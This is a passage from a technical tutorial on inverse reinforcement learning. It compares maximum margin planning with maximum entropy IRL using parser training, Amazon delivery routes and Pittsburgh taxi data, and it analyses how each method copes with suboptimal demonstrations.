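### Actions the expert never took

With a full model of the MDP, the learner can compute m for the other actions exactly by solving a set of linear equations. With a simulator and a way to consult the expert's policy, it can try each action and average the results. With recordings in which someone sometimes took those actions, it can fit m using a standard method for estimating long-run values. Arora and Doshi also describe an extension, CSI, that estimates the transition probabilities when they are unknown.

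Often only the expert's own trajectories exist. For that case Klein and colleagues propose a heuristic, which they say falls outside their analysis. They assume that any other action merely delays the expert's action by one step, so that

m(s, a) = γ m(s, expert's action) for every other action a.

Under this assumption, the expert's action beats the others by a margin of 1 only if wᵀm ≤ γwᵀm − 1, so the expert's remaining cost wᵀm must be at most −1/(1 − γ), or −10 when γ = 0.9. Because this condition doesn't depend on the alternatives, the learner just assigns negative costs (rewards) to the places the expert goes, regardless of which action the expert chose there. If all costs were positive, every delay would appear to reduce the total cost. A general MDP solver can handle negative costs, but A* can't.

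The published experiment used this heuristic, so it doesn't test the method the theorem describes. Klein and colleagues simulated a car on a busy three-lane highway. The expert optimised a hand-written reward that favoured speed and penalised collisions more heavily than leaving the road. The learner's 729 features recorded only which combination of positions and speed the car was in. Klein and colleagues trained the learner on between 9 and 400 of the expert's transitions and repeated each test 50 times.

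With about 100 transitions, SCIRL did as well as Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and both came close to the expert. Feature matching had the exact model of the simulator during training, and 70 iterations took roughly a hundred times as long as one run of SCIRL. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten. This comparison favours SCIRL, because its driving policy came from solving the simulated MDP under the learned reward, while the classifier had to act on its scores alone. SCIRL removes planning from training, but using the learned reward still requires it. The experiment didn't include maximum margin planning.

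### Training a parser is the same problem

A parser splits a sentence into nested phrases. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2008) showed that training a parser on correctly parsed sentences is an IRL problem, with the person who parsed the sentences as the demonstrator. The state is a partly built tree, and an action expands one phrase by a grammar rule, for example splitting a verb phrase into a verb and a noun phrase. Each rule has a reward, each action has only one possible outcome, and the best parse is the path to a complete tree with the highest total reward.

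Any IRL algorithm can therefore train a parser, so Neu and Szepesvári could compare several on real data with thousands of demonstrations. They wrote the algorithms in one notation and found close relationships between them. Maximum margin planning becomes the perceptron when its loss and its penalty on large weights are both set to zero. With multiplicative steps, the perceptron becomes MWAL, which looks for a policy at least as good as the expert's under the least favourable weights. Policy matching instead adjusts the costs until a slightly randomised planner chooses the expert's action in each state as often as the expert did.

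They trained 3,392 rule weights on newspaper sentences of up to 15 words, using about 30,000 hours of computing time. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. These results are without a penalty on large weights:

| Training method | F1 on one test section (%) | Mean F1 in ten-fold cross-validation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule frequencies (baseline) | 84.5 | 86.1 |
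| Perceptron | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MWAL | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Maximum margin planning | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Policy matching | 88.0 | 88.3 |

In cross-validation, which repeats the test on ten different parts of the data, the last three methods were significantly better than the perceptron and MWAL but not significantly different from one another. Policy matching had led maximum entropy by 0.8 points on the single test section, but this lead disappeared in cross-validation.

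Without the weight penalty, maximum margin planning differs from the perceptron only in using a loss, so the 0.6 points between their rows are a fairly clean estimate of what the margin adds. To add the loss, Neu and Szepesvári raised the cost of rules in the correct tree instead of lowering the cost of the others, but this has nearly the same effect because every parse of a given sentence uses the same number of two-way splits. The gain is real but small, and it may not carry over to robots, because parsing has no noisy terrain or wandering drivers.

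Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm scored 76.8% on the test section, below the baseline. Neu and Szepesvári had left out its mixture of policies because a parser should always return the same tree for a given sentence. Maximum margin planning also trained faster than maximum entropy. Its 100 passes took about 8 hours, compared with 13 for maximum entropy, which needed the 50 best trees for every sentence instead of one.

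### The suboptimality loss

Operations researchers arrived at the structured hinge loss from another direction. In inverse optimisation, an expert repeatedly solves an optimisation problem whose constraints are known, and the learner has to recover the objective from the expert's decisions. A standard measure of fit is the suboptimality loss, which for a planner is

wᵀFᵢμᵢ − min wᵀFᵢμ,

the demonstration's cost minus the lowest cost of any plan. It is zero whenever the demonstration is optimal, so zero weights fit perfectly.

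Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, subtract a distance d(μᵢ, μ) between the two decisions inside the minimum:

wᵀFᵢμᵢ − min {wᵀFᵢμ − d(μᵢ, μ)}.

They call this the augmented suboptimality loss. If the distance counts the cells in which the plans differ, it is a structured hinge loss, and they point out that with a penalty on the length of w their problem becomes maximum margin planning. The three-route example shows what the extra term does:

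| Weights (road, grass) | Suboptimality loss | With the distance term |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |

The plain loss can't tell zero weights, or weights under which all three routes tie, from weights that clearly favour the demonstration.

Inverse optimisation also applies to decisions other than paths, and Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues give a version for problems that mix whole-number choices with continuous quantities. They also supply the guarantee for approximate planners that Ratliff and colleagues lacked. If the solver's answer at each training step is within ε of the lowest augmented cost, the training objective ends up within about ε of its minimum, plus a term that shrinks as training continues. On a long route, though, ε may still exceed the whole hinge loss.

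### Which of the consistent weights to choose

The geometry behind this work also gives a reason for preferring a wide margin. The weight vectors that make every demonstration optimal form a cone. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) shows that if the true vector could be anywhere in this cone, the safest choice is the circumcentre, the direction whose largest angle to any consistent vector is smallest. If weights and decisions are scaled to size 1, the worst possible shortfall on a new problem is sin α, where α is that largest angle and is at most 90 degrees. The shortfall can reach 0.5 when α is 30 degrees and 0.17 when α is 10 degrees.

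Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the consistent vector farthest from a given candidate is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They instead use the incentre, the direction farthest from the edges of the cone. Each edge comes from a demonstration, so the incentre tolerates the largest disturbance to the data. They find it by solving for the shortest w under which each demonstrated plan beats every alternative by at least the distance between the two plans' feature totals. This is maximum margin planning with that distance as the loss, and a loss that counts cells gives the incentre only by coincidence.

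The circumcentre can also fail when problems arrive one at a time. Besbes and colleagues show that a learner who always uses it may lose a fixed amount in every round and learn nothing from it. With their corrected algorithm, the total shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas with earlier methods it grew with the square root. The 2026 algorithm of Gupta and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of rounds. All three results hold for an expert who never makes a mistake.

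### Delivery routes from Amazon's drivers

Real drivers make mistakes, and Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues tested the augmented loss on their routes in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023). Amazon had released 6,112 routes by experienced drivers in five American metropolitan areas in 2021, and challenged researchers to predict the order of stops on 3,072 others. Each driver starts at a depot, visits a given set of stops and returns, so the planner is a solver for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the lowest-cost round trip.

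Amazon had blurred the coordinates of the stops for privacy, but each stop was labelled with its delivery zone, and drivers usually finished one zone before entering the next. The researchers therefore learned a cost for travelling between each pair of zones, starting from straight-line distance. They trained with the subgradient method, taking one step after each route. Subtracting the loss changes only the costs of individual links, so the loss-augmented problem is still an ordinary travelling salesman problem, and the same solver can be used both in training and to plan new routes.

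With only learned costs, the method scored 0.0535 on Amazon's measure of dissimilarity, where lower is better, which would have placed 11th among the 48 finalists. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues then noticed from the zone labels, as some contestants had, that drivers tend to finish a group of similarly labelled zones before leaving it. They added fixed penalties for breaking such patterns, changed the sampling of training routes, and reached 0.0302, which would have placed 2nd.

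Most of that improvement should not be attributed to the learner. The starting distances are measured in degrees of latitude and longitude and are far below 1, so a penalty of 1 almost entirely determines the order of the groups, whatever the learned costs are. Training on a fifth of the routes already gave 0.0334. The researchers also worked two years after the contest, when the contestants' findings had been published.

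About 32% of zones in the predicted order were in the wrong position, but the predicted zones were usually close to the correct ones, and such errors barely affect the score. For the largest depot, with 1,133 routes averaging 23 zones, five passes took 78 minutes with an exact solver. An approximate solver took 70 minutes and scored 0.0306, so the approximation did little harm to the score here.

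Contestants who used IRL in its usual step-by-step form did poorly. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues attribute this to the number of states. Each state has to record which zones the driver has already visited, and 23 zones allow more than 8 million combinations. Inverse optimisation avoids this problem by using a specialised solver to plan the whole round trip, much as maximum margin planning uses A*.

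Each cost applied to only one pair of zones, so the program had to use straight-line distance when a test route included a zone that was missing from the training data. Crusher's cost functions instead took terrain features as inputs, so they could assign a cost to ground that no demonstration had crossed.

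## Pittsburgh taxi routes: the maximum entropy alternative

Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh supplied the demonstrations for the first large application of maximum entropy IRL. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS recordings from 25 drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km) in 12 weeks. Their cost function took features as inputs, as Crusher's did. They gave every possible route a probability and looked for the weights that made the drivers' actual routes most probable, rather than requiring those routes to beat every alternative by a margin.

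Drivers disagree enough about routes to make the maximum entropy approach attractive. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No route got more than 8 votes under any conditions, and 15 of the students changed their choice with the time of day or the weather.

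### Matching totals and assuming nothing more

The method starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's expected feature totals equal the demonstrator's. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should match those totals on average over the same trips. Many probability distributions over routes satisfy this requirement. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* describes an extreme case in which the model avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles until it reaches the required totals.

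Maximum entropy IRL chooses the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(μ) log P(μ), where the sum is over all routes μ. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly, so this choice adds no preference beyond what the feature totals require. To find the distribution, we attach a multiplier to each constraint: a vector w for the feature totals and a number κ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(μ) to zero gives

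−log P(μ) − 1 − wᵀFμ − κ = 0,

and therefore

P(μ) = exp(−wᵀFμ)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(−wᵀFμ).

The multipliers w are cost weights, and a route's probability falls exponentially with its cost. The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and a route that costs 1 more is about 2.7 times less likely. This fixes the scale of the weights, whereas maximum margin planning fixes it through the loss field.

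The best weights are those that make the recorded routes most probable. With N trips, each with its own start and goal, training minimises the negative log-likelihood

(1/N) Σᵢ (wᵀFᵢμᵢ + log Zᵢ(w)).

This function is convex when costs are linear in the features. In the three-route example with both weights at 1, the costs of A, B and C are 6, 4 and 3, so their probabilities are 3.5%, 25.9% and 70.5%. The demonstrated route, A, has a negative log-likelihood of 3.35.

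If ten drivers make this trip and eight take A, one takes B and one takes C, they cross an average of 5 road cells and 0.5 grass cells. The model matches these averages when g = 2r + 0.82, where r and g are the costs of a road cell and a grass cell. It then gives A, B and C probabilities of 78%, 15% and 7%. These differ from the observed 80%, 10% and 10% because the model has to match only the average cell counts, not the share of drivers on each route. If all ten drivers took A, no finite weights would be best, since raising g would always make A more probable. A penalty on large weights, which *Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses, keeps the weights finite.

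Matching the totals restores Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal expected cost, but only for routes drawn at random from the model. A planner using the same weights would always return route A, which has 6 road cells and no grass, so it would not match the drivers' totals.

Economists reached the same formulas from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that econometric models of this kind treat people as choosing optimally but responding to factors the researcher can't see, so their choices look random to the researcher. For example, a driver who detours around a parade is not making a mistake, even though the detour looks wasteful based on the recorded features.

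### Summing over every route

Z is a sum over far too many routes to list, but dynamic programming makes it manageable, as it does shortest-path planning. Let c(s, a) be the cost of action a at s, and s′ the place it leads to. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives the procedure in terms of costs:

1. Set Z(goal) = 1 and work backwards, computing Z(s) = Σ exp(−c(s, a)) Z(s′) over the actions available at s. This is the combined weight of all routes from s to the goal.
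2. Set Z′(start) = 1 and work forwards in the same way, so that Z′(s) is the combined weight of all routes from the start to s.
3. Compute the expected number of times the driver takes action a at s as Z′(s) exp(−c(s, a)) Z(s′)/Z(start).
4. Multiply these expected visits by the feature vectors and add up the results to get the model's expected feature totals.

At each junction, a shortest-path algorithm keeps only the lowest-cost continuation, whereas the maximum entropy algorithm combines all of them by summing e^(−cost) and taking the negative log. If two roads lead from a junction to the goal, with costs 1 and 2, the lowest cost is 1, but the "soft" cost is −log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.69. The second road reduces the soft cost even though it is the worse choice.

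The program limits the number of steps because road networks contain loops, which can make the sum infinite. The calculation also has to include every road that might carry some probability, while A* can ignore most of the map. For speed, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes in their Pittsburgh experiments.

### The two gradients

Both methods compare the demonstration's feature totals with the model's:

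| | Maximum margin planning | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for one trip | wᵀFᵢμᵢ − min {wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ} | wᵀFᵢμᵢ + log Σ exp(−wᵀFᵢμ) |
| Gradient | Fᵢμᵢ − Fᵢμᵢ* | Fᵢμᵢ − Σ P(μ)Fᵢμ |
| Gradient for three routes at (1, 1) | (6, −3) | (5.3, −2.6) |

Here μᵢ* is the single best plan on the loss-augmented map, and the sums are over all plans. Each learner moves the weights against the gradient, so both lower the cost of road and raise the cost of grass. The maximum entropy gradient is slightly smaller because its average gives some probability to A itself, which contributes nothing to the difference. The margin gradient becomes zero once the demonstration beats every other plan by its required margin, while the maximum entropy gradient does so only when the average totals agree.

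### From the average to the best plan

A temperature ε connects the two losses. Each plan's weight becomes exp(−cost/ε), and the log of the summed weights is multiplied by ε. A plan whose cost is δ above the minimum then has exp(−δ/ε) times the weight of a minimum-cost plan. As ε falls towards zero, this ratio goes to zero for every δ above zero, so the average over all plans approaches the minimum-cost plan. If several plans tie for the minimum, they share the weight equally.

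Lowering the temperature doesn't produce the structured hinge loss by itself, because the plain likelihood contains no margin. The loss has to go inside the exponent as well, so that each plan's weight is

exp(−(wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ)/ε).

Hazan, Schwing and colleagues (2012), in *Blending Learning and Inference in Structured Prediction*, use this form to treat support vector machines and probabilistic models as one family. Their loss becomes the structured hinge loss at ε = 0 and is never below it at higher temperatures, so it is also an upper bound on the planning loss. At weights (1, 1), the three-route example gives:

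| Temperature | Without the loss field | With the loss field subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 (maximum entropy IRL) | 6.13 (softened margin) |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 6.01 |
| Limit as ε falls to 0 | 3 (suboptimality loss) | 6 (structured hinge loss) |

Researchers have discovered the softened margin more than once. *Sequence Prediction with Neural Segmental Models* (2017) equates boosted MMI, a speech recognition loss, with the "softmax-margin" that Gimpel and Smith proposed independently in 2010. Hengel's variant of Deep LEARCH, which combined loss augmentation with expected visits, resembled these methods.

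Choosing between margin and likelihood means deciding whether to subtract a loss field and whether to learn from one competing plan or a weighted average of plans. These decisions are separate, but an experiment comparing maximum margin planning with maximum entropy IRL changes both at once.

### The Pittsburgh comparison

Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a graph with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. They fitted the taxis' GPS recordings to these roads with a particle filter, a program that simulates many possible vehicles and keeps those that best match the readings. They then split the fitted recordings into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. They discarded around 30% of these as too short, too noisy or too circular, and used a fifth of the rest for training and the remaining 7,403 for testing.

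The cost function had 22 features. They recorded how many miles of a route fell into each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and how many times the driver went straight on or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. All trips shared one set of weights. Given a trip's start and destination, each method predicted a single route:

| Method | Average share of distance matched (%) | Trips with at least 90% matched (%) |
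|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from estimated travel times | 72.38 | 43.12 |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29 | 46.56 |
| Action model, most probable route | 77.30 | 50.37 |
| Action model, lowest-cost route | 77.74 | 50.75 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79 | 52.98 |

Maximum entropy IRL beat maximum margin planning by 3.5 percentage points in distance matched and 6.4 points in near-complete matches, or about 475 more test trips. Both differences are statistically significant, though moderate in size. Maximum margin planning beat the fastest route by only 2.9 and 3.4 points on the same measures, so maximum entropy IRL roughly doubled the gain from learning in distance matched and nearly tripled it in near-complete matches.

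The action model in the table gives each turn at a junction a probability proportional to exp(−Q), where Q is the lowest cost of reaching the destination after that turn. It normalises the probabilities separately at each junction instead of over whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The action model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, and these percentages can change for the return trip. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third.

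Neither answer is always right. If the two routes that share a road differ only in the last block, most people would see them as one option with a small variation, so 50% for the separate route seems more sensible. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) proposes a broader class of models because the classical one is limited in how it captures the structure of a network.

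On the taxi data, the action model's weights achieved about two thirds of maximum entropy IRL's improvement over maximum margin planning. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from treating the drivers' choices as random rather than from normalising over whole routes. The two probabilistic methods differ more in the probabilities they give the drivers' actual routes. Maximum entropy IRL had an average log-probability of −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the action model, so it made a typical route almost three times as probable. Maximum margin planning doesn't define such probabilities.

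Ziebart and colleagues attribute the margin method's worse performance to imperfect demonstrations, but one table of results isn't enough to establish the cause. They don't specify the method's loss field or how they tuned it, and the loss field can change which routes the learned costs favour. A badly implemented baseline is unlikely because Bagnell, one of the inventors of maximum margin planning, was a co-author, but the researchers were also presenting the rival method. On Neu and Szepesvári's parsing data, the two methods did not differ significantly in cross-validation.

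Better features and more data helped at least as much as the change of method. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* added time of day, day of the week, traffic reports and a separate feature for each road segment, and trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. Maximum entropy IRL then matched 82.6% of the distance and almost completely matched 61.0% of the trips, gains of 3.8 and 8.0 points. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the features from that of the additional trips, and it doesn't include a maximum margin baseline.

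Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later tried the published 2008 algorithm on taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, training on 13,551 trips and testing on 5,808. It matched only about a tenth as much of the drivers' routes as the shortest path did, while their exact calculation matched more than the shortest path. The published algorithm starts its backward pass at every state, as though a trip could end anywhere. This problem probably didn't affect the Pittsburgh results, because that study used a fixed set of good routes and the companion paper's version starts only at the goal.

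### Predicting where a driver is going

A probability for every route also makes it possible to guess an unknown destination. If a taxi has driven from A to B, Bayes' theorem makes the probability of destination D proportional to

P(D) × Z(B to D)/Z(A to D),

where P(D) is the probability of D before the trip and each Z sums over all routes between the two places. The ratio is high if the driving so far has brought the taxi efficiently closer to D, and low if the taxi has been heading away from it.

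After a fifth of the trip, this method's estimates were off by 5.8 km, compared with about 7.3 km for Predestination, the best earlier system. Later in the trip, the two did about equally well. Taxis are a hard test because they go to more places than ordinary drivers. A margin-trained cost function can rank the routes to each destination, but it has no built-in way to convert a cost difference into a probability.

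### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy IRL gives a distribution over routes, but it still returns a single weight vector. Gammelli and colleagues introduce it as a search for a distribution over reward functions, although the formulas that follow define a distribution over trajectories. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, does keep a distribution over reward or cost functions. It starts with a prior probability for each weight vector w and updates it by

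P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | w) P(w).

At the first of the two thickets, the detour costs 10, and the straight route costs 12 under weights (1, 1) and 306 under (1, 50). If route probabilities are proportional to exp(−cost), the demonstrated detour has probability 88% under the first weights and almost 100% under the second. A learner that started with equal belief in both would now give them 47% and 53%, which are too close to determine the route at the second thicket. The detour there costs 20, while the straight route costs only 12 under (1, 1), so if the driver took that detour too, the probability of (1, 1) would fall to about 0.03%.

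Ramachandran and Amir used the action model for the likelihood and sampled from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits more probable weights more often. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that finding the single most probable weights under that model is a non-convex problem. Sampling avoids choosing one weight vector, but it requires solving a new planning problem for each set of weights tried. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the approach as difficult to scale and say it has been demonstrated only in fairly simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs.

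### When actions have random outcomes

On a road map, every turn has one outcome. For general MDPs, where an action can have several outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies a path's weight exp(−cost) by the probabilities of the transitions along it. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it can make the modelled driver far too willing to take risks.

For example, a vehicle can take a safe road at a cost of 10 or try to cross a river. Half the time it gets across at a cost of 5, and half the time it gets stuck at a cost of 100. The successful crossing has a weight of 0.5e⁻⁵, which is 74 times the safe road's e⁻¹⁰. The model therefore gives a successful crossing a probability of almost 99%, although no driver can succeed more than half the time. Gleave and Toyer explain that the error comes from letting the driver choose a lucky outcome for a small extra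 cost, here log 2.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the driver's choices, given what the driver knows at each moment. Its calculation averages over chance outcomes and applies the soft minimum only to actions:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = −log Σ exp(−Q(s, a)).

The first sum is over next states and the second is over actions. The driver takes action a with probability exp(V(s) − Q(s, a)). Trying to cross the river now has an expected cost of 52.5, so the driver almost always takes the safe road. Gleave and Toyer show that the causal model reduces to the original one when every action has a single outcome, so the correction does not affect the taxi routes.

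## What margin and likelihood each do with ambiguous and suboptimal demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues blamed imperfect demonstrations for the margin method's lower score on the Pittsburgh taxi routes. It is a common view that margin methods break down when people don't behave optimally and that probabilistic methods cope. Gleave and Toyer, for instance, stress that people frequently deviate from optimal behaviour in complex tasks and that a model of people has to allow for this. But a demonstration can be imperfect in at least four ways:

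- Several plans are about equally good, and drivers split between them.
- Drivers make random errors.
- Drivers share a bias, for example because none of them knows about a new tunnel.
- The learner can't represent the cost that matters, for example because a bog looks like a meadow to its sensors.

Split preferences are a weakness of the margin method. Shared bias and missing features mislead both methods, and random errors can mislead either one, depending on the kind of error.

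### Drivers who split between routes

Suppose three separate roads, P, Q and R, lead to the goal, and drivers take them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Let the loss be 1 for predicting any road other than the one driven. If all three roads cost the same, every driver's hinge loss is 1, because the demonstrated road should win by 1 and only ties. Now lower the cost of P by a, where a is at most 1. The hinge loss falls to 1 − a for drivers who took P and rises to 1 + a for the others, so the average is

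0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a.

The average hinge loss is lowest only when all three costs are equal, so the planner has no basis for choosing P. A likelihood model recovers the proportions by setting P's cost log(4/3), or about 0.29, below the others, and a planner using those costs always takes P.

With a 60, 20, 20 split, the average hinge loss is 1 − 0.2a, which is lowest at a = 1, so the margin method also picks P. Its choice changes when P's share crosses 50%.

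With three roads, the choice of prediction makes little difference, since predicting P is wrong 60% of the time and predicting Q or R is wrong 70% of the time. It matters more when the remaining drivers scatter. Suppose the shortest way across a field is 10 cells and nine other ways take 12 cells each. If 40% of drivers take the shortest way and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the shortest is six times as popular as any other. If grass costs c per cell, the average hinge loss for c up to 0.5 is 0.4(1 − 2c) + 0.6(1 + 2c) = 1 + 0.4c, so the margin method sets c to zero and learns nothing about distance. The likelihood model accounts for there being nine longer ways, and infers a cost of about 0.9 per cell.

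The corridors used for Crusher's maps would fix this case if the shortest way lay inside the corridor around each drawn route.

### When minimising the hinge loss gives the best prediction

A training loss is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the costs, leads to the plan with the lowest expected loss. Liu showed in 2007 that for an all-or-nothing loss, the margin method is consistent only if one answer always has probability of at least one half. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach analysed other losses in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (2022).

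Their main result is negative. With more than two possible answers, the margin method can be consistent only if the loss L is a distance, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, and if every three answers y₁, y₂ and y₃ have some answer z that lies between each pair:

L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂), and likewise for the other two pairs.

The answer z may be one of the three. The all-or-nothing loss fails this test because any two roads are at distance 1 and nothing lies between them. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the method is consistent for any distance measured along a tree (a network without loops). They leave open whether their condition is always sufficient. They also extend Liu's majority result to every loss that is a distance.

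Three parallel streets, west, middle and east, form a simple tree. Let the loss be 1 between neighbouring streets and 2 between west and east, and let drivers take the west street 40% of the time, the middle 20% and the east 40%. The best single prediction is the middle street, with an expected loss of 0.8 compared with 1 for either of the others. The margin method finds this prediction, as its average hinge loss is 1.6 when the middle street costs 1 less than the others and 1.8 when all three cost the same.

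A likelihood model does worse here if the robot minimises cost. The model reproduces the 40, 20, 40 split, so it gives the middle street the highest cost and the planner never takes it. To choose the middle street, the robot would have to use the model's probabilities to compute each cell's expected loss, then plan on that map instead of the cost map.

Most losses for paths don't meet the condition. Suppose all routes have the same number of cells and the loss counts the wrong cells. If three routes share no cells, a single route lying between every pair would have to share half its cells with each of the three, which is impossible. The 40, 30, 30 problem therefore also arises with the Hamming field. When routes differ in length, the loss depends on which route is the demonstration, so it isn't symmetric and the theorems don't cover it.

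The smoothed field also breaks the triangle inequality. With σ set to 3 cells, the loss per cell is 0.11 for driving one lane away from the demonstration and 0.36 for two lanes away, more than the 0.22 the inequality allows. Even the majority guarantee then no longer holds. If 60% of drivers use the west lane of a three-lane track and 40% use the east lane, the middle lane has the lowest expected loss, 0.11 compared with 0.14 for the west lane, but the hinge loss is lowest when the learned reward favors the west lane. This mistake is harmless because the robot ends up only one lane from the middle.

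The theorems also assume that each map can have its own costs, whereas a planner uses the same weights on every map. Sharing weights can help. Suppose P, Q and R are a highway, a main street and a back street of equal length, and that on a second map 90% of drivers choose the highway over the other two kinds of road. The average hinge loss is 1 + 0.2a on the first map and 1 − 0.8a on the second, or 1 − 0.3a overall, so the margin method now selects the highway on both. Sharing can also hurt, because consistency provides no guarantee when no available weights can produce the ideal costs.

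### Restricting the competitors

Nowak-Vila and colleagues propose a restricted margin, which compares the demonstration with mixtures of plans instead of its single strongest competitor. A mixture q gives each plan μ a probability q(μ), and the loss is

demonstration's cost − min Σ q(μ)(cost of μ − loss of μ),

where the minimum covers only those mixtures for which the demonstration would itself be a best prediction. If the demonstration is P, these are the mixtures in which P is at least as likely as Q and at least as likely as R.

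With the 40, 30, 30 split, lowering the cost of P by a gives an average restricted loss of 2/3 − a/15. This is lowest at a = 1, where the planner returns P and the loss is 0.6, exactly the expected loss of predicting P. But the restricted loss is no longer an upper bound on the planning loss of each demonstration. When a is close to zero, the planner returns P, so a driver who took Q has a planning loss of 1 but a restricted loss of about 0.67.

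The restricted margin is consistent whenever the ordinary margin is. It is also consistent if every best prediction is a plan that some drivers take. Routes on a map violate this condition. Suppose half the drivers take one road and half take another of the same length, and the two roads cross midway. A route that switches roads at the crossing has the same expected loss as either road, even though nobody takes it.

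The bigger obstacle is computation. A* can find the strongest single competitor but can't search the permitted mixtures, and Nowak-Vila and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for any particular kind of structured output. Another loss, the max-min margin, is always consistent. It replaces the single minimisation with a game in which one side picks a mixture and the other picks the best prediction for it.

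### Random errors

The 50% threshold often applies to each choice along a route rather than to the whole route. This matters for long routes, because hardly anyone drives one without a mistake. Suppose a route passes 20 bushes, the left side is better at each one, and a driver goes left 70% of the time, independently at each bush. Only about one route in 1,250 is right at every bush. But if the costs and losses add up bush by bush, the hinge loss is a sum of 20 two-way losses, one for each bush, and left is the clear majority choice in each. The margin method therefore learns to go left at all 20.

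The margin method loses the strength of the preference. With a loss of 1 at each bush, the left side's learned cost is lower by exactly 1 whether drivers choose that side 70% or 90% of the time. A likelihood model makes it lower by 0.85 at 70% and by 2.2 at 90%. This makes no difference while the two sides are otherwise the same, but it can matter when the planner must decide how long a detour to take to reach the better side.

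The likelihood model can draw this finer conclusion only because it assumes a particular kind of error. Rawat and Rust show that mistakes become exponentially rarer as the lost reward grows if people maximise their reward plus random shocks with an extreme-value distribution. But the likelihood of many lapses doesn't depend on how much reward is lost. A driver talking to a passenger is as likely to miss a turn when the wrong road adds 50 km as when it adds 1 km.

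Suppose drivers take the longer of two roads on 5% of trips, whether it adds 1 km or 50 km, and that each difference occurs on half the trips. The maximum likelihood weight on distance is then about 0.063 per km. With that weight, the model predicts that drivers will take the shorter road only 52% of the time when the difference is 1 km, although they do so 95% of the time. The 50 km mistakes dominate the fit because the model can make them plausible only with a small weight on distance.

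This error carries over into planning. If the same drivers avoid a patch of brush on 95% of trips when the routes through and around it are equally long, the model gives the patch a cost of log 19, or 2.9. The robot will therefore drive up to 47 km out of its way to avoid one patch.

The margin method does no better. With a loss of 1 for any wrong road, it sets the cost of distance to 0.02 per km and the cost of the patch to 1, so the robot will accept a detour of up to 50 km to avoid the patch. The margin and likelihood losses both grow in proportion to the cost of a demonstrated mistake, so a few high-cost mistakes can outweigh many low-cost correct choices.

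A likelihood model is easier to repair, because its assumption about errors is explicit. Adding a 10% chance that the driver picks between the two roads at random accounts for the 5% of wrong choices at any distance. Changing the temperature doesn't do this, because a single temperature still makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) found that maximum likelihood did best on all the problems studied, but it compared maximum likelihood with policy matching and MWAL rather than maximum margin planning.

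The hinge loss has no obvious place for such an assumption. An engineer can still discard demonstrations that fit badly, as Crusher's team did.

### Shared mistakes and missing features

If no driver knows about a new tunnel, they will all drive over the hill. When the features include tunnels, both methods learn weights that penalize tunnels, and data from more drivers only reinforces this. If the features don't distinguish the tunnel from any other road, no sensible weights can explain the longer route. The planner may then use the tunnel anyway, which is probably what the drivers would have wanted.

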